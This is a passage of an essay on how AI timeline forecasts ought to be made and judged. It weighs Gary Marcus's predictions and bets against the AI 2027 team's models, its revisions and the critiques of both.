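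The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions. Of the 59 it made from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses. Only two of its ten predictions for the following year were hits. As the report points out, most of these were unlikely events, and someone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen could score well without being informative. A hit rate of 53% would be impressive for events with a 30% chance but poor for events with an 80% chance, which is another reason to publish probabilities along with predictions.

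### Marcus's own forecasts

Someone who says that AI won't do something by 2030 is also making a forecast. The programmer Dan Luu has examined people on both sides. In 2022, Luu reviewed predictions by futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong and badly reasoned. Luu later reviewed the predictions of Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*.

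Marcus does fairly well on dates and definitions. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, drew up ten challenges to test where AI would be at the end of 2027. He has also made predictions for 2029, which people can bet on in the prediction market *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. One is that driverless taxis will be available in fewer than half of the world's cities with at least 100,000 people. Another is that humanoid home robots over five feet tall will still be demonstrations. Both would be fairly easy to settle, but his prediction that specialised models will still beat general chatbots in "many domains" would be harder.

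Marcus's scoring is weaker, because he does much of it himself. In September 2026 he wrote that the number of challenges AI had solved, out of ten, "still looks to be approximately zero". A separate verdict on each challenge, with reasons, would be more useful. The creator of the 2029 market calls Marcus's grading of his own 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable" and plans to go by general consensus instead.

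The largest outside count of Gary Marcus's record is Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026). Goldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter and had the AI models Claude and ChatGPT grade them. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and did best with specific technical criticisms. But noticing a flaw in an existing system is a different skill from predicting what the next one will do. The grading also used evidence only up to March 2026, before AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture or solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

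Marcus's most embarrassing forecast is probably his reported dismissal of Eric Schmidt's prediction about mathematics as "pure fantasy". The evidence is second-hand, because Todd links the phrase to a post on X by another account, codytfenwick. It's also unclear from the phrase whether Marcus was rejecting the achievement itself, its timing or some broader claim of Schmidt's. If he meant that AI wouldn't solve a major open problem within a year or two, he had turned out to be wrong by September 2026, about 14 months after Schmidt spoke.

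Many people besides Marcus were wrong. Todd's 7% for a Millennium Prize solution earns a Brier score of 0.86 if the Navier–Stokes solution counts. Marcus would score 0.98, only slightly worse, if "pure fantasy" meant 1%. Unlike Marcus, Todd published a number, so readers can calculate exactly how wrong he was.

Marcus has since given AI some credit in mathematics, calling the unit distance result "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026). He has also objected on X to the assumption that success on "highly verifiable" maths problems automatically carries over to everything else. His objection is reasonable, because an AI can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and much other work can't be checked this way. He could make it testable by naming a task whose results a computer can't check and giving a probability that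 AI will master it by a certain year.

Marcus's most absolute forecast has a date but no probability. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) tells readers that they needn't worry about that scenario. The forecast can be scored only if it is right, because otherwise nobody will be alive to score it. If humanity survives to 2030, he will have been right, but someone who gave extinction a 5% chance will have a Brier score of 0.0025, close to a perfect 0, so the result will barely distinguish between them.

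Marcus has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, and Musk hasn't replied. A bet is a real commitment, but an offer at even odds shows only that Marcus thinks Musk is more likely to be wrong than right. Marcus falls short of the standard that forecasters should publish their probabilities.

### Objections to a strict standard

An emergency planner might write about a dam bursting on Christmas Eve to help the town notice that half of its fire crews would be away, without predicting that the dam will burst. A scenario about AI can be useful in the same way even if its author thinks it unlikely, and demanding base rates would miss the point. The author should still say how likely they think the main event is, because readers can easily mistake a vivid story for a prediction. If the author presents the dates as a forecast, the other duties apply too, though not every detail needs a probability.

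A forecaster can also consider a base rate and rightly give it little weight. Tetlock's nuclear specialists beat the base rate by using what they knew about particular countries. Someone predicting Anthropic's revenue next year would learn very little from what Herbert Simon expected in 1960. The second duty therefore allows forecasters to give a reason for not adjusting their forecasts.

Critics may reply that forecasters can write "considered and rejected" without changing how they forecast. The Good Judgment Project's results give this worry some support. In its last year, the project judged some forecasters partly or wholly on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues report that judging forecasters this way added about 21 words to an explanation but improved accuracy by less than half as much as the training did. A strict code for AI forecasters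 could likewise make their reports longer without changing the predicted dates much.

A written reason gives critics something specific to dispute. Suppose a forecaster dismisses past missed deadlines on the grounds that earlier forecasters had only hunches, while today's have measured trends. A critic can answer that Moravec had a measured trend too, in computing speed. The forecaster then has to explain why today's trends are a better guide to AGI than that one was.

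The duties also take time, and punishing every omission would favour people who never commit to a forecast. Muehlhauser notes that turning a vague expectation into a precise forecast can take considerable skill and effort. Expecting all six duties from a researcher who answers a podcast host's question with "maybe 2032" would be unreasonable. A team should meet all six if it publishes a long report, invites readers to plan around its dates and cites its forecasting record as a reason to trust those dates.

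## Whether the authors of AI 2027 ignored the history

It is fair to hold the *AI 2027* team to all six duties, and Marcus was right that the team's case left out the field's missed deadlines. But the team also published later dates than the one in its story, and the evidence since then favoured Marcus at first and later the team.

### Two models and three sets of dates

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) argued for the story's early date in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power.

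The first model in AI 2027 extrapolates the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In March 2025 the best AI could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and AI 2027 assumed this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of human work. Eli Lifland thought the horizon would have to be ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

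Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take six years and end in 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case all 16 would take three years. He also expected AI to speed up AI research. His median from the whole model was August 2027, so the early date depended heavily on progress accelerating.

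The second model starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and estimates when AI will match the best humans on it. It then adds time for seven ways real work differs from the benchmark, such as much larger programs and vague instructions with no automatic scoring. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and Jurkovic's to 33.

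Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also gave estimates for the gaps in the second model, and these add up to 75 months. They were especially doubtful that AI would soon work well without a score to check itself against. In the RE-Bench study, AI agents checked their scores roughly ten times as often as human experts.

The supplement also contains "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which each forecaster adjusted the models' output for whatever they thought the models left out.

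| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| 80% range, all things considered | 2026 to after 2050 | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to after 2050 |

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* already had the same three all-things-considered medians in April 2025, so the team didn't add the later dates in response to criticism.

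Lifland explained in January 2026 why his forecast was later than those of his models. He thought the models might rest on confused thinking, be badly framed or leave out something important, and other models and rules of thumb mostly gave later dates. Moving the median from August 2027 to the middle of 2030 makes the wait from April 2025 about 2.3 times as long, while moving it from the second model's median of December 2028 makes the wait 1.4 times as long. Both figures fall within Todd's range of 1 to 3 for company promises. Lifland's adjustment was therefore about as large as a correction for delays would have been, but he didn't give past delays as a reason.

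### What the supplement contains about past failures

Lifland and Jurkovic used plenty of historical data, such as METR's measurements since 2019 and the falling price of running AI models. They did not discuss the predicted dates for AGI that had already passed, or work out how late earlier AI products had been.

The last of the seven gaps, which covers "unknown unknowns", comes closest to an allowance for delays. Lifland estimated it at 5.5 months, Jurkovic at three and FutureSearch at almost 15. Including such a gap is appropriate, because problems nobody listed often make projects late. But none of the forecasters based their estimates of it on how late earlier projects had been.

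Lifland drew more on the history when he explained another gap, the one for work without automatic scoring. He wrote that he and others had repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI improved on easily checked benchmark tasks, but that its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. This fairly describes the recent record, in which forecasts have missed in both directions. He used these observations to justify a median of six months and a very wide range, from less than one month to 45 months.

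He had also once made a correction much like the one Marcus wanted. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards early dates, or had entered the field because they already believed in them. A year later he found he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he moved his median to 2050. That experience may partly explain why he made no explicit correction of this kind in 2025, but the supplement doesn't mention it.

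*AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed its scenario, and cites as an example a shorter scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He foresaw American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step. The team added that he also got many things wrong.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander listed some of Kokotajlo's errors. Kokotajlo had expected the export controls in 2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which had not appeared. In two of these three errors, the date he predicted was too late, so his record gave him little reason to make the next forecast later. But it was one person's record over four years, and the team had chosen to cite it because it was good.

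The team has since published a lot about its own errors, but not about the field's. In December 2025 it replaced both models with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which covers the automation of coding, then the automation of research judgment, and then an intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up. The post compares the new model's results with those of the old models but has no section on missed deadlines.

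### Why the story kept its early date

While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander said they left the story's timeline unchanged because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". Others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean events had about a one in five chance of moving faster.

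In his interview with AXRP, Lifland gave one reason for writing a story: people often talked about AI possibly taking over, but few had worked through what that would look like. Such a story has to put each event in a particular month, and can't date it "2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050".

On the original front page of *AI 2027*, the team mentioned only in a footnote that its medians were later than 2027. In November 2025 it added a similar note to the main text to prevent misunderstandings. Before then, anyone who read only the story could easily have thought the team expected AGI in 2027.

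The team also wrote the story one period at a time, and a reader later pointed out that this can make events move too fast. A writer who keeps choosing the most likely next step will usually reach the end sooner than the most likely total would suggest. In the second model, for example, Lifland's median for the scoring gap was six months, but his distribution had a long tail of slow outcomes, and its single most likely value was only about two weeks. A writer who allowed two weeks for the gap would therefore probably be too early.

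It's unclear how much this affected the scenario. Lifland's second model also had 2027 as its most likely year, and the team worked through the story twice and ran about 25 tabletop exercises. But the builder in the kitchen example makes a similar mistake if he plans for the most likely length of each job without checking how long whole kitchens take.

### Marcus's multiplication and his history argument

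Marcus's calculation that eight steps with a 5% chance each have a 4 in 100 billion chance of all happening depends on the steps being independent, which he said he assumed for simplicity, and not on the history of delays. If instead the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.8^7, or about 1%, which is more than 200 million times as high.

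He called 5% generous but didn't derive it, and he named only a few of the steps, such as reliable AI and particular political choices. He also counted only one route to the outcome. Splitting a detailed story into enough uncertain steps can produce a tiny probability, even for a story that later comes true.

Marcus's stronger point was about the order of events. He thought that AI agents had little chance of becoming "great" at AI research by the end of 2025, as the scenario required, and that if they were late, everything after them would be late too. The second model partly allows for this because it adds the gaps in sequence and gives each a long tail. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, which doesn't fit Marcus's complaint that the team extended every exponential trend indefinitely.

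His most relevant example of a delay was GPT-5, because the time between major models is much closer to the scenario's subject than driverless cars are. OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 for well over two years and still hadn't released it, while the scenario had Agent-3 arriving within about three months of Agent-2. The team had a reason to expect shorter gaps, since thousands of copies of Agent-2 would be doing the research. That may justify departing from the base rate, but the team would have made a stronger case by giving the base rate first.

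Marcus read the supplement and called it thoughtful. He noticed that its forecasters allowed for a superhuman coder arriving much later than 2027, possibly after 2050, and he objected that the scenario needed many other things too. He wrote that the scenario was off "by years if not decades". The supplement's forecasters partly agreed that it was off by years, since FutureSearch's median was 2033, six years after the scenario's date.

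### The models and the data they hadn't been tested on

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models and their code. titotal wanted the team to compare its models with earlier AI progress, whereas Marcus had asked for a comparison with earlier forecasts.

One of titotal's main objections was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. AI's time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, no matter where it starts. Another reader changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

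titotal also ran the equation for AI's help with research backwards. It implied that progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate in the supplement was between 3% and 30%. In another test, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they would have liked to test more of the model against data, but that this wasn't feasible for a model that included everything they thought important. They called it the "least bad" one available and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a widely shared graph that didn't show a typical result of the model. Lifland also asked which better model people should use instead. titotal refused to offer one and recommended plans that would work under many timelines.

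A forecaster needs some model, and a weak one can be better than a hunch. But if the best available model is this sensitive to the choice of curve, its output should get only part of the weight in a forecast. Lifland's median of 2030 suggests he thought so too. titotal didn't discuss the all-things-considered forecasts, because the supplement included so little detail on how the forecasters had arrived at them.

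Lifland had already revised the models in May, following suggestions from another reader. The changes moved his median 18 months later in the first model and 15 months later in the second, mostly by better allowing for diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance takes more research than the last. In December the team reported a programming error that had made the second model's median about nine months too early. All these corrections made the forecasts later, as someone who knew about the planning fallacy might have guessed, but the model's next big error made its forecast too late.

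### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published a history of their medians for AGI. The older figures are approximate, because some come from differently worded questions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
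| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Between 2021 and April 2025 Kokotajlo's date hardly changed, so his expected wait fell from about eight years to three. In the older record, by contrast, forecasters of every period predicted about the same wait. Kokotajlo wasn't just repeating a comfortable number of years, though this doesn't show that his date was right.

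In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus announced that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was an exaggeration, since a median of 2030 means roughly even odds that it would. Marcus also declared that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", a much more confident forecast than any in the supplement.

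Several newspapers then made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the new medians with 2027, the year used in the story, which had been the team's most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, the results behind their overall figure of 65% varied widely:

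- The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months after the leading company's did in the scenario.
- METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph.

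AI 2027 depended most on its prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research, and that prediction was far too high. A critic calculated from the team's own estimates that the speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted for that point. The figure was so low partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Marcus was therefore right to doubt that AI would be great at research by the end of 2025.

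A pace of 65% corresponds to a delay ratio of about 1.5, and the team's later figure of 75% corresponds to 1.3. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. When Lifland and Kokotajlo counted each prediction separately instead of by category, the average was 75%.

By August 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again, though the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described the change as slight. In February Kokotajlo had expected coding to be fully automated in 2029. By August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

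The big change in the forecast came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

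The AI 2027 team estimated the date for the superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027. Extending people's own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the team's existing model that matched METR's figure gave a median of February 2027. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself.

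METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace was between 1.3 and 3 times its historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be much smaller than 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't settle on why their model had been so wrong. Until they can explain the error, they have reason to distrust both the model's earlier and later dates.

If the 1.7-fold figure is roughly right, it also weakens Marcus's argument about the order of events, because the first delay did not push back everything that came after it. AI became useful for research late, but a year later it was speeding research up by more than the scenario had predicted.

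Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage on whether AI can do ten tasks they drew up together. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those odds the bet favours Marcus even if he thinks AI has only a 10% chance of falling short, so it shows little about his confidence. In September 2026, before METR published its estimate, he counted about zero tasks solved.

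### Whether the omission was a fault

AI 2027 should have included the missed deadlines, but calling the omission "inexcusable" is too strong. Few people who forecast AGI have done as much as its team, which defined its milestone carefully, published wide ranges and printed outside forecasters' later dates next to its own. The team has also since recorded its revisions and graded its predictions, including the bad ones.

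AI 2027 made the mistake of using only the favourable half of the forecasting record. It cited Kokotajlo's earlier success and opened its scenario with the predictions of three company heads. Both arguments rely on who has predicted what, so readers also needed to know how such predictions had usually turned out, which a single page could have covered.

The team could have argued on that page that the old AGI dates deserve little weight, since they would all have been wrong whether AGI was near or far. That would have been a good answer to Simon's and Minsky's predictions, but a weaker one to the record of late products. The second model's gaps between benchmark scores and real programming closely resemble the gap between a demonstration of Duplex or a driverless car and a working service.

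Lifland's move to 2030 may have taken all of this into account. But a reader in April 2025 couldn't tell whether past delays accounted for two years of that adjustment or none of it, and so couldn't argue about whether it was the right size.

### Whether a correction would have helped

Multiplying the predicted waits by 1.3 to 1.5 would have removed most of the overall error in the scenario's 2025 predictions, though it would have made the revenue forecast worse.

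The scenario's later dates are harder to judge because they haven't passed yet. It has a superhuman AI researcher arriving in September 2027, 29 months after publication. Multiplying that wait by 1.73, the midpoint of Todd's range, gives 50 months, or June 2029. The corrected date will be more accurate than the original if such a system arrives after the summer of 2028. If the team's November forecast is right, the correction makes the date less accurate.

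A correction to the models could have been narrower. METR's trend already includes companies' past release delays, so adding them to the time horizon would have counted them twice. Lifland's other six gaps, which total about 24 months, don't include these delays. Multiplying only those gaps by 1.73 adds about 18 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and less if AI speeds up research. FutureSearch got a bigger increase by judging each gap separately.

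Correcting the forecasters' medians looks worse on current evidence, because they had already moved those medians later than the models' estimates. Multiplying the wait until Lifland's median of mid-2030 by 1.73 would have put a superhuman coder in 2034, but by November 2026 he expected an even more capable system in 2027.
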